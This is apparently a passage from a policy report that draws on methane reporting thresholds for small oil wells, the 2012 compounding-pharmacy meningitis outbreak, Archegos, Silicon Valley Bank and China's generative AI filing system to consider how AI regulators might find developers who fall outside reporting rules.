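Most companies in the programme do not measure most of their methane. EPA's *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010), the final rule, tells them how to calculate it. Many wells have pneumatic controllers, for instance, which use gas pressure to open and close valves and release some of the gas as they work. The operator counts the controllers of each type and multiplies:

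yearly emissions = number of devices × standard hourly rate × hours in use

Other sources need software that simulates a tank or a gas dryer, and a few need a flow meter. Small equipment often gets the simplest method. For a tank that receives less than 10 barrels of oil a day, the operator multiplies the flow by a standard factor.

The answer is only as accurate as the standard rate. EPA's 2024 revision of the rule included a default of 8.8 cubic feet an hour for one common type of controller, or about 77,000 cubic feet a year. The Independent Petroleum Association of America (IPAA), a trade group, thinks the rate should be closer to 3.7, or about 32,000 a year. In a letter asking the agency to rewrite the rule, IPAA (2026) adds that the original rate came from a 1995 study of 19 controllers. Nineteen devices is a poor basis for a national rule, even though the association has an obvious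 interest in lower figures.

A standard emission rate can be too high for equipment in good order and still miss most of the problem. If a valve on a tank sticks open for a month, an operator who multiplies the number of tanks by a standard rate may report the same emissions as in any other month. The rules cover this operator, who followed them, so the error is not caused by a gap in coverage.

### Measurements from the roadside and the air

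The main evidence on small wells is *Methane emissions from US low production oil and natural gas well sites* (Omara, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues, 2022), which covers sites that produce no more than 15 barrels of oil a day, or gas with the same energy content. In 2019 the United States had about 565,000 of these sites on land. They made up 81% of active well sites but produced only 5.6% of the country's oil and gas.

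The study combined 240 measurements, 230 from six earlier studies and ten new. Researchers measured methane in the air downwind of each site and calculated the emission rate from the concentration and the wind. Some also released a second gas nearby at a known rate for comparison. They did not need the operators' permission, and the operators did not know about the measurements in advance.

The sampled sites emitted an average of 2.6 kilograms of methane an hour. If every low-production site emitted that much, the total would be nearly 13 million tonnes a year, which is implausible because the best estimate for all American well sites is 7.6 million. The average was too high because the sample contained too many of the more productive sites and a few enormous leaks. Omara and colleagues therefore modelled the largest 5% of emitters separately, related emissions to output for the rest, and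 allowed for sites where the instruments had detected no methane. Their adjusted average was 0.8 kilograms an hour, or about 4 million tonnes a year across all low-production sites. That is 54% of all well-site methane, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 75%.

That interval is wide because the sample included few large leaks. Twelve sites, the top 5% of the sample, produced about half of its emissions. All the researchers worked at the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for limits on methane. But even at the bottom of the range, sites with 5.6% of the output would emit more than a third of the methane.

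Aircraft have found much larger leaks. Omara and colleagues matched methane plumes from an aerial survey of the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, to 62 low-production sites. The sites were emitting about 50 to 800 kilograms an hour, and together they emitted 30 times the methane they reported producing. A leak of about 100 kilograms an hour would pass the 25,000-tonne threshold by itself if it lasted all year. But a flight shows only what a site emits at that moment, and Omara and colleagues estimate that only about one in 2,000 low-production sites in the basin leaks this badly.

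Size was a poor guide to which sites would leak. Earlier studies had found only weak links between a site's emissions and its output or age. Field teams often traced the methane to neglected equipment, such as rusted tanks and wellheads covered in weeds, and could sometimes hear or smell the leak. An official looking for the worst sites would learn more by visiting a random sample than by ranking sites by production.

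### How much of the methane the threshold leaves out

The undercoverage formula from the start of the report shows what would happen if a rule covered only the more productive sites. Omara and colleagues' figures imply the following averages.

| | Low-production sites | All other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 565,000 | About 133,000 |
| Share of oil and gas output | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| Methane per year | 4 million tonnes | 3.6 million tonnes |
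| Methane per site per year | About 7 tonnes | About 27 tonnes |

The bias would be 0.81 × (27 − 7), or about 16 tonnes per site. Reports would give an average of 27 tonnes when the true average is about 11, and would leave out more than half of the total. The invented example of 10 large laboratories and 5,000 small developers had the same pattern.

The error reverses when emissions are measured per barrel. Low-production sites emit roughly 20 times as much methane per barrel as other sites, so leaving them out would make American oil and gas appear to emit about half as much per barrel as it does. An AI regulator could face the same reversal. Small developers might have few incidents each but many per thousand users, and reports from large laboratories would include neither figure.

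The real programme covers far more small sites than this, because it counts all of an operator's wells in a basin together. According to IPAA, EPA expected in 2010 that the rule would cover about 600,000 wells, including 350,000 low-production ones. That is about 60% of the low-production wells in Omara and colleagues' data. If the other 40% emit as much as the average, they emit 1.6 million tonnes of methane, or about a fifth of the total from all well sites. This rough estimate combines figures from nine years apart, but it is close to the 19% that EPA expected the threshold to miss. EPA has not given an exact share. *What percentage of emissions from petroleum and natural gas systems are reported*, an EPA help page for companies, says that emissions below the threshold are hard to quantify.

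The reporting threshold explains only part of the emissions that officials missed. EPA also publishes a national inventory, which includes an estimate for wells that do not report. Its figure for all well sites in 2019 was 3.4 million tonnes, less than half of the 7.6 million that researchers estimated from measurements for 2015. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 tonnes would have brought in thousands more operators, but they would have used the same calculations. Similarly, extending AI reporting to more developers would achieve little if the new reports relied on tests that miss dangerous behaviour.

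The inventory also shows how an estimate for wells that don't report can go wrong. EPA takes averages from wells that report and applies them to all wells. EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks 1990-2021* (2022), a memo on possible changes to the method, considers using a separate average for each basin. In one of the two Appalachian basins, companies had reported only 26 oil wells, which averaged 4.88 controllers each, compared with 1.37 nationally. Many of the region's oil wells belong to operators that do not report, and nobody knew whether those wells had as many controllers. EPA's national estimate of methane from controllers was 1.70 or 1.86 million tonnes, depending on how it treated basins with low coverage, and most of the difference came from Appalachia.

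### Small sites that belong to large companies

Most small wells belong to operators that own many of them. Just over half of the country's more than 11,000 operators own five or fewer low-production sites, but 770 operators own more than 100 each and together hold 77% of these sites, or about 435,000. Officials could therefore reach most of the sites by dealing with fewer than 800 companies.

AI has some sources of this kind. Amazon's Ergo may fall below California's threshold, and a large laboratory's smaller models certainly can. Extending basic duties to every model from a company that already reports would cost little, because officials know whom to ask and the company already has the staff. This would not cover models that unaffiliated individuals modify.

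Ownership also varies by region. In the Barnett Shale in Texas, operators with 11 to 50 sites own most of the least productive sites. Reporting is a real burden for these firms. A site that produces two barrels a day earns about $51,000 a year before costs if oil sells for $70 a barrel. An operator would need about 125 low-production sites in a basin to reach the reporting threshold through methane, at the average emission rate that Omara and colleagues found. Yet IPAA says many smaller operators must pay to have their emissions calculated just to confirm that they fall below the threshold.

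The association wants to exclude the least productive wells and to count wells together only if they are close to each other and share equipment. In its 2010 comments, it compared the basin rule to treating every McDonald's in Texas as one restaurant. Its complaint about paperwork is fair, and a simple test based on the number of wells could spare most small operators the full calculation. The association's proposed definition would lose much more information. EPA's comparison suggests that counting by something close to a single site would leave out most of the emissions, including emissions from large companies.

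The programme may soon collect very little from the industry under any definition. In 2024 EPA revised the oil and gas rules to fill gaps in the data. A year later it proposed to suspend reporting until the 2034 reporting year for nine parts of the industry, including onshore production, and to end it for local gas distribution (EPA, 2025). It had not made a final decision by October 2026, when an interim rule moved the deadline for 2025 figures to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). Congress has also struck down the rule for charging companies for excess methane (EPA, *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*). *Trump plans to loosen restrictions on methane emissions from oil drilling* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a separate plan that concerns limits on emissions, not reporting.

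### A pharmacy that worked like a factory

The methane rules missed sources at small oil wells because of a reporting threshold and the way emissions were calculated. Reporting rules missed a compounding pharmacy because the company was in the wrong legal category.

Compounding pharmacies prepare drugs for patients when no standard product meets their needs. For example, they might make a liquid version of a drug for a child who cannot swallow tablets. American states license these pharmacies, while drug manufacturers register with the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews their products and inspects their factories. This division of oversight makes sense when a pharmacist prepares a few doses at a time for people with prescriptions.

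The New England Compounding Center, in Framingham, Massachusetts, held a pharmacy licence but supplied hospitals and clinics across the country in bulk. It had not registered as a manufacturer, so it did not have to meet federal manufacturing standards or report injuries to the FDA. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 vials of an injectable steroid from three contaminated batches. Clinics in 23 states gave the drug to roughly 14,000 people, mostly for back or joint pain.

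Fungus in the vials caused meningitis, strokes and infections of the spine and joints. By October 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 753 cases and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors later put the deaths at more than 100. A doctor in Tennessee, rather than a report from the company, revealed the problem by telling the state health department about one patient with a rare form of meningitis. Within days investigators had found others who had received the same injections.

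A count of pharmacies would have shown little of this danger. The average compounding pharmacy made small quantities and the great majority hurt nobody, but one company with a national market accounted for an entire outbreak.

### Ten years of warnings

Officials had known about the company for a decade. In 2002, the FDA and the Massachusetts pharmacy board investigated it after patients fell ill, including some who had meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid. The two agencies met in early 2003 and decided that the state would take the lead. In 2006, the board settled the case on terms that let the company avoid probation.

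The FDA sent a warning letter later that year about other products. The company disputed it, the agency took until 2008 to reply, and federal inspectors did not return before the outbreak. In July 2012, Colorado regulators told Massachusetts regulators that the company was shipping drugs without prescriptions for individual patients. Massachusetts did not act on the complaint before people began to fall ill.

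The FDA blamed the law, and its commissioner told Congress after the outbreak that the agency needed clearer authority. A section of a 1997 statute had exempted compounding pharmacies from several federal requirements if they met certain conditions, including a restriction on advertising. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that this restriction violated free speech. Federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether the rest of the section was still valid, so the agency's powers varied by region.

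Republicans on the House committee that investigated the outbreak, and the consumer group Public Citizen, answered that the FDA could have acted under the powers it had. A company that makes drugs in bulk without prescriptions is acting as a manufacturer, however it is licensed, and the agency had already inspected this one and threatened it with enforcement. Their argument was the stronger one about this company. Legal doubt made a court case riskier, but it does not explain why the agency failed to inspect again for years after its own warning. The FDA had a stronger point about compounding in general, because it could not easily plan inspections of companies that did not have to register.

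The company had also disguised bulk orders as prescriptions. At the trials of its owner and staff, prosecutors showed that employees had used made-up patients, some named after celebrities. The gap in the law was only part of the problem, because a pharmacy could stay in the lightly regulated category by giving false information, and the state seldom checked.

### A new category that companies could choose

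Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013. It restored the 1997 conditions without the advertising restriction and created a category between pharmacy and manufacturer, the "outsourcing facility". An outsourcing facility registers with the FDA each year, pays a fee, follows federal manufacturing standards, and reports its products and serious patient injuries. In return, it can sell compounded drugs to hospitals without a prescription for each patient or FDA approval for each drug.

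Registration is voluntary, but a compounder that doesn't register may only fill prescriptions for individual patients. This gives firms with hospital customers a good reason to register. A compounder that wants to break the rules has no such reason and won't be on the register. A voluntary registry of AI developers would also have to give companies a good reason to join.

Few companies joined the scheme, and a decade after the law passed, the FDA's list had fewer than 100 facilities. At the time of the outbreak, an industry association had estimated that about 7,500 American pharmacies specialised in compounding, but most of those serve individual patients and don't need to register, so comparing the two numbers makes the scheme look worse than it is. The share of the bulk supply that comes from registered facilities would be a better measure.

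Evidence on whether hospitals buy compounded drugs from registered facilities is incomplete but fairly encouraging. In 2019 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that most did, though a few still obtained bulk supplies from companies that had not registered. By asking the buyers, the inspector general found sellers that were missing from the FDA's list. A regulator could similarly ask hospitals or banks which AI models they use.

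The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2016 that data on the total amount of compounding were scarce. Some groups it consulted also complained that doctors had trouble getting drugs to keep in their offices. Registration did not guarantee safe products, and FDA inspectors found problems with sterile production at many registered facilities. They were able to find these problems because they knew where to go and had clear authority once they arrived.

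### Why AI is harder to check from outside

Anyone with the right instrument can detect methane from a public road, but AI leaves no comparable physical trace. Tests of a model show what it can do, but not how often people use it to cause harm. A tonne of methane also has the same effect on the climate whichever well it came from, while AI incidents range from trivial errors to possible catastrophes. The finding that small wells emit about half of the methane therefore does not indicate what share of AI harm comes from small developers.

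The pharmacy case differs in another way, because regulators had the company's name, address and licence, along with several complaints, but lacked clear authority and the persistence to use the authority they had. Developer E, the university laboratory, is also easy to find but outside the legal category that carries duties. A new category could help with developers like E, but not with anonymous people who modify open-weight models.

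Drug vials also carry batch numbers. Once doctors recognised the infections, investigators could use these numbers to trace cases in many states to three batches from one supplier, and clinics knew which vials to stop using. Fraudulent messages and malicious code usually carry no such identifier.

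## Financial supervision before Archegos and Silicon Valley Bank failed

Financial regulators have better records than regulators of wells or pharmacies do, because every insured American bank sends them a balance sheet four times a year. Two failures still caught them unprepared. Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that did not have to register as an adviser, cost its banks more than $10 billion in 2021. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had grown quickly under rules that Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed, collapsed within two days in March 2023.

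### A firm with one family as its client

American firms that manage other people's investments normally register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can inspect them and collects information about what they manage. Family offices, which invest the money of one rich family, mostly avoided registration before 2010 because firms with fewer than 15 clients were exempt. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 financial crisis, ended that exemption. The SEC's proposed rule *Family Offices* (2010) explains that Congress created a separate exclusion so that family offices would not have to register or apply for individual exemptions.

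The SEC's final *Family offices* rule generally exempts an office from the law on investment advisers if it serves only family clients, however large its assets. That law exists mainly to protect clients, and a family has little need for government protection from its own staff. This reasoning leaves out the banks that lend to a family office and anyone who owns the same shares.

Archegos managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, who had run the hedge fund Tiger Asia. In 2012 Tiger Asia pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and Hwang and the fund settled insider-trading charges for $44 million. Hwang returned outside investors' money and turned the fund into a family office, a type of firm with fewer reporting duties.

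### Shares that Archegos did not own

Archegos made most of its bets through total return swaps. In a swap on a million shares priced at $100 each, the bank would pay Archegos $10 million if the price rose to $110, and Archegos would pay the bank $10 million if it fell to $90. Archegos also paid a fee and gave the bank cash or securities, called margin, as protection. The bank usually bought the million shares itself so that its gains and losses on them would offset those on the swap.

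Caixin Global's *Incompetence Caused Archegos Bust That Wiped Billions From Chinese Edtech Firms* (2021) lists Archegos's large positions in GSX Techedu, Tencent Music, Vipshop and Baidu, all held through swaps. Archegos also bet heavily on the American media companies ViacomCBS and Discovery.

Investment managers with at least $100 million in American-listed shares must publish their holdings every quarter on a form called 13F. Family offices have to file it too, but swaps do not count, as The Corporate Law Academy's *Analysis of the Week* points out. The banks owned the shares, so they appeared in the banks' reports. An investor reading them would have seen several large banks with big holdings in the same companies and no sign of Archegos.

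According to American prosecutors, Archegos's own capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in the year to March 2021, while its positions grew from about $10 billion to $160 billion. By then, a fall of about 22% in the value of those positions would have wiped out its capital. ViacomCBS's share price dropped sharply that month, the banks demanded more margin, and Archegos defaulted on 25 March.

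### What each bank could see

Each bank knew the size of its own swaps with Archegos but had to rely on Archegos for information about swaps with other banks. To see why the total mattered, suppose investors can sell 2 million of a company's shares each day without a large fall in price. A bank that holds 10 million shares because of its swaps expects to sell them in five days. If six banks each hold 10 million and all start selling at once, they need 30 days, and the price will probably collapse long before they finish.

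Archegos's staff also misled banks about its positions elsewhere. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

| Bank | Loss on Archegos |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | Nearly $3 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | About $0.9 billion |
| UBS | About $0.9 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | No significant loss |

The banks' limited view only partly explains these losses. Paul, Weiss (2021), the law firm that Credit Suisse hired to investigate, drew partly on more than 80 interviews and concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous" (quoted in Axios, *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management*, 2021). Archegos repeatedly exceeded the bank's exposure limits (The Trade, *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*). Yet the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos days before the default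 (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*).

Goldman Sachs did not know the full size of Archegos's positions either, but it sold its shares early and lost almost nothing. Credit Suisse could have avoided much of its loss by enforcing its own limits. Better information about Archegos's total positions would have been more useful to the banks that were trying to be careful and to officials responsible for the whole market.

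Regulators may have had some of the information they needed about Archegos. American rules required swap dealers to file quarterly reports on their risk exposures, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net. Each report would have shown only one dealer's share of Archegos's positions. Officials needed to add up the positions across banks, and nothing public suggests that they did so before the default. Reports from cloud providers about AI developers would have the same weakness unless somebody combined the reports on each developer.

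### Proposals after Archegos

The most useful change was one that Dodd-Frank had already called for. Dealers must now report swaps on individual shares to central databases that the SEC can search, but the requirement took effect only in November 2021, 11 years after the law and eight months after Archegos defaulted. The SEC can now look up one firm's swaps with several banks, which no single bank could do, but its staff still have to run the search and recognise a dangerous total.

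The SEC wanted the public to see large positions as well. In December 2021 it proposed requiring anyone with a large swap position in a company's shares, generally $300 million or more, to disclose it by the next business day. Investment firms objected that rivals would copy their strategies or trade against them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

A bill in the House of Representatives would have limited the exclusion from registration to family offices with no more than $750 million in assets. Most small offices would have remained exempt, but Archegos would have had to register even at the start of its last year, when it had about $1.5 billion. The bill passed a committee in July 2021 but never became law, so a family office as large as Archegos can still avoid registering.

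Bank regulators focused on the lenders. In December 2021 the Federal Reserve told banks to obtain better information about a fund's size, borrowing and largest positions before lending to it. In 2023 American and British authorities fined UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, nearly $390 million for Credit Suisse's handling of Archegos. These measures give banks reasons to ask more questions, but a borrower can lie in reply, as Archegos did.

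### A threshold raised from $50 billion to $250 billion

Silicon Valley Bank was always visible to regulators because it held a banking licence and examiners inspected it regularly. The debate over its failure is about how strict the rules it faced were and how firmly officials enforced them.

Dodd-Frank applied enhanced supervision to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups faced stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, and stricter rules on capital and liquidity. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and liquidity is its ability to pay people who want their money back. Many smaller regional banks complained that the rules treated them like Wall Street's largest firms.

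In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The American economy grew by a little over a third in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so raising the threshold in line with growth would have brought it to only about $69 billion.

The law let the Federal Reserve keep some requirements for banking groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. In 2019 the Federal Reserve divided large banking groups into four tiers, a policy known as tailoring, and gave most groups in that range the lightest requirements. SVB's parent company had much less than $250 billion in assets when Congress changed the law, but it grew quickly as technology start-ups deposited money they had raised from investors.

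| End of year | Assets of SVB's parent company | Position under the 2018 law and 2019 tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $57 billion | No enhanced standards |
| 2019 | $71 billion | No enhanced standards |
| 2020 | $116 billion | Not yet in a tier, because the test used a four-quarter average |
| 2021 | $211 billion | Lightest of the four tiers |
| 2022 | $212 billion | Lightest of the four tiers |

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, less than three months before it failed. Under the 2010 threshold, its parent would have had enhanced duties throughout the period in the table. Under the new rules, the parent entered the lightest tier in mid-2021, and its first official stress test would not have come until 2024.

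### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because newer ones paid more. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of securities and said it needed more capital. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. They took out $40 billion the next day and were expected to request another $100 billion the day after, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Together those sums were about 80% of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

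### Lighter rules or weak enforcement

Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had done too little about those they found. Its fourth conclusion was that tailoring and a less assertive approach had made supervision less effective.

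The review argued that tailoring had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. Higher requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient, according to the passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. A shortfall would have forced managers to act months before the run, although no ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to repay most of its deposits in two days.

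The claim about a less assertive approach has weaker support. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called the review's conclusions on this point its most interesting and also its "most nebulous". In September 2023 the Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had failed to adjust as SVB grew, although their examinations had identified various weaknesses (summarised in ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB*, 2023). The law firm Davis Polk stresses that the inspector general blamed tailoring for less intensive supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

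SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had found serious problems with its liquidity management in November 2021, 16 months before the run. More examinations would have achieved little if officials had treated the new findings as they treated the old ones.

The Federal Reserve ordered another inquiry because internal staff had done the first one quickly and with a limited scope, according to its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, presented the initial findings in September 2026. In *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, Once (2026) reports the consulting firm Starling's conclusion that staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it was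 unclear who could make decisions. Bowman said that tailoring had not caused the delays.

There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned Starling's connections to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 tailoring, and noted that Bowman had voted for it. Bowman defended Quarles partly by pointing out that he had stepped down as vice chair in October 2021, before the worst weaknesses appeared. But the 2019 rules still applied to SVB when it failed.

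The two reviews are more compatible than their sponsors suggest. Examiners' reluctance to act can explain why they did not press SVB to fix known problems, while tailoring can explain why the bank's formal requirements were lower. The evidence for the examiners' failure is stronger because the open findings were on record, while the effect of stricter rules has to be estimated. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases, which triggered the losses but also affected many banks that survived.

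The case is a warning against judging AI oversight by the number of developers that report. An official who receives an alarming incident report needs the authority to respond, a deadline for doing so and managers who will support the decision. One of the Federal Reserve's recent changes addresses this need by requiring examination teams to send senior supervisors a monthly report on any matter where the team was unsure whether to act.

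### Higher thresholds again

The Federal Reserve has otherwise been loosening supervision. Bowman, who took charge in 2025, has cut the supervision division by about 30%. After SVB failed, regulators proposed capital rules that would raise requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16%. They reduced the planned increase for the largest banks to 9% in 2024, and the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise another version in December 2026.

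The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the asset thresholds that trigger stricter oversight, according to a September 2026 Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares to Lift Thresholds That Trigger Stricter Bank Oversight* (2026). A fuller account of the Reuters story in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times says the Fed was considering raising its top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion and the lower threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion. Banks say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff and systems, and that the thresholds discourage mergers. Only Congress can change some requirements, including stress tests for banks in the $100 billion tier.

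A bank of SVB's final size would still be above the new lower threshold, but supervisors would have less time to prepare for a bank that grew as quickly. SVB's parent added about $95 billion in assets during 2021, or about $8 billion a month. At that pace, a bank would grow from $100 billion to $150 billion in about six months.

In testimony on 1 December, Bowman said that the Federal Reserve was also working on a way to update fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Bowman argues that inflation and economic growth can push a bank over a fixed threshold even if its relative size and risk stay the same. Senator Katie Britt has backed a bill to index bank thresholds, according to Williams' *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (2026).

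Regularly updating thresholds makes sense for banks because a $100 billion bank becomes a smaller share of the economy as it grows. This reasoning does not apply to the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, which officials could only raise, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when the economy grows.

### Bank assets and AI revenue

Size is a fairly good measure of the damage a bank can do. A bank buys most of its assets with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, so its total assets roughly indicate how much they could lose and how much the bank might have to sell in a panic. The measure has limits, though. SVB's uninsured depositors and long-term bonds made it more fragile than many banks of the same size.

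An AI developer's revenue is less closely tied to the harm its model could cause than a bank's assets are to the harm its failure could cause. Developer B, for example, has trained a frontier model but earned no revenue. Bank assets are also easier to interpret, because accounting rules define them and examiners check them. Revenue is equally well documented, but it mainly measures what customers have paid.

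Bank regulators also have the advantage of knowing about banks before they cross a threshold, because the thresholds mostly determine how strictly regulators supervise a bank. SVB's parent already filed quarterly balance sheets when it had $71 billion in assets, so officials could watch it triple in size over the next two years. California, by contrast, may not hear of an AI start-up until after it has crossed the compute threshold.

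## Registries and other ways to find developers who do not report

China comes closest to giving AI regulators the kind of list that bank supervisors start with, because it requires companies to register many public AI services with the government, whatever the size of the model or the company. Some proposals would instead find developers through the companies that rent them chips or host their models, or by testing widely used models.

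### Three ways onto China's lists

China has two filing procedures and a simpler registration for apps that use somebody else's model.

| Procedure | Who must complete it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Public services whose algorithms could influence public opinion | An online form and a self-assessment |
| Generative AI filing | Public services that generate text, images or other content | Documents and official tests before launch |
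| Registration | Apps that directly call a model that has already been through filing | A simpler procedure at a local office |

Algorithm filing began in China in March 2022 with rules for systems that recommend posts, videos and products. A company must give its name and the algorithm's type and purpose within ten working days of starting a service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and describes the filing as largely a formality.

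Generative AI filing is much harder. The company sends its provincial internet regulator a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, says the process typically takes two to five months. Most generative products also need an algorithm filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this combination "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

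Scholars disagree about whether this is a registry or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang has stressed that companies only have to file their assessments, while Matt Sheehan points out that officials withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise's account of the testing supports Sheehan's view in the case of chatbots and other services open to the public.

The public sees much less than officials do. The lists give each service's name, owner, province and approval date, sometimes with a short description. The self-assessments that companies uploaded for algorithm filing were not public when the Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined the system. Officials do not publish a list of models that failed to gain approval.

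### How many entries come from small firms

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations for the end of 2025. Filings grew by two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled.

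The lists do not record company size, but Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* allows a rough estimate. It combined the algorithm filings for content-generating tools with the generative AI filings and found 3,739 entries from about 2,000 companies in April 2025. Twenty of the best-known technology companies together had 341 entries, and organisations with ties to the state had about 834. These two groups may overlap, so other companies had at least about 2,560 entries, or 69% of the total.

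Some of those companies are large firms from other industries, such as Tesla, so 69% is not the share from small firms. But California's and New York's laws would impose duties on very few of those companies. Many entries are also derivatives of other models. Trivium China suspects that most of the 971 tools with "large model" in their names are lightly fine-tuned copies of models like DeepSeek's and Qwen.

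Money may explain some of this participation. Qian reports that dozens of Chinese cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) for each filing. These payments could more than cover a small developer's costs, and they give companies a reason to come forward that American registries don't offer. They also make the number of entries a poor measure of original development, because some companies may file mainly for the payment.

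Nobody knows how many companies should be on the lists but are not. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed the process. Universities and research institutes had built 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had completed the process, more than 100 other models had not completed it either, though some of the companies behind them may have been waiting for approval or had no public service.

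Enforcement figures suggest a larger problem, though they do not separate missing filings from other violations, such as unlabelled AI content. In April 2026 regulators began a campaign against AI products that broke the rules, including by failing to file. By July they had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to a government statement carried by Xinhua. That is over six times the number of services and apps on the generative AI lists in October.

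Companies that distribute apps also help regulators. Huawei's app store now checks whether a generative AI service has completed its filing, so a developer that ignores the regulator can lose access to customers. Apps must also show users the name and number of the model they use.

### What China leaves out

The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explicitly exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. An earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" such products for public services, but according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the final version dropped the reference to development. The government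 therefore chose to leave this gap while it was trying to encourage the industry.

As a result, a laboratory can run a powerful model internally for months without filing. A company can also put a model's weights online for foreigners to download, or launch a service abroad while it waits for approval at home. Bit Wise suggests the procedure may encourage companies to do this. Chinese regulators therefore may not have tested the models that most concern American officials.

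The lists are also poor at showing updates. Qian found that they mostly track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry. An official relying on the list in January 2025 would have known about DeepSeek but would have seen no new entry for R1.

The exemptions make it hard to judge coverage from the number of companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 generative AI companies were founded in those six months, far more than the lists contain. Many of them may have nothing on the market yet or sell only to other businesses.

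### The price of testing every chatbot

The main drawback is censorship. The rules require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They also ban content that harms the nation's image, along with content that most countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism. The insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials concentrate on the content a model will produce. Little is public about whether officials also look for advanced hacking or biological abilities, so broad coverage does not mean they know much about catastrophic risks.

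A start-up that waits five months for approval also has to pay its staff throughout, and competitors may release better models in the meantime. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator could not keep up and was considering full checks only for riskier models.

Another government could copy China's wide coverage without its approvals. It could ask every company with a public AI service for its name, a contact and the name of the underlying model, and let the service start at once. Such a list would provide less safety information than China's tests, but it would give officials much less control over speech.

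| Developer | With a public service in mainland China | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A: established laboratory | Generative AI filing and algorithm filing | None |
| B: start-up without revenue | The same as A | None |
| C: foreign open-weight entrant | The same as A for its own chatbot; local companies that offer its model have their own duties | None for publishing weights |
| D: small fine-tuner | Probably the same as A | None |
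| E: university biology laboratory | Probably none, unless its tool could influence public opinion | None |

Developer D's position is the most unusual. It has few or no duties under American laws and the EU's one-third rule, but according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that changes a model's weights will probably need a full filing. AppInChina sells filing services, so it has a reason to encourage caution. C would face another obstacle if it offered its chatbot from abroad, because regulators can get services blocked for breaking the rules.

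### Four proposals and who would have to act

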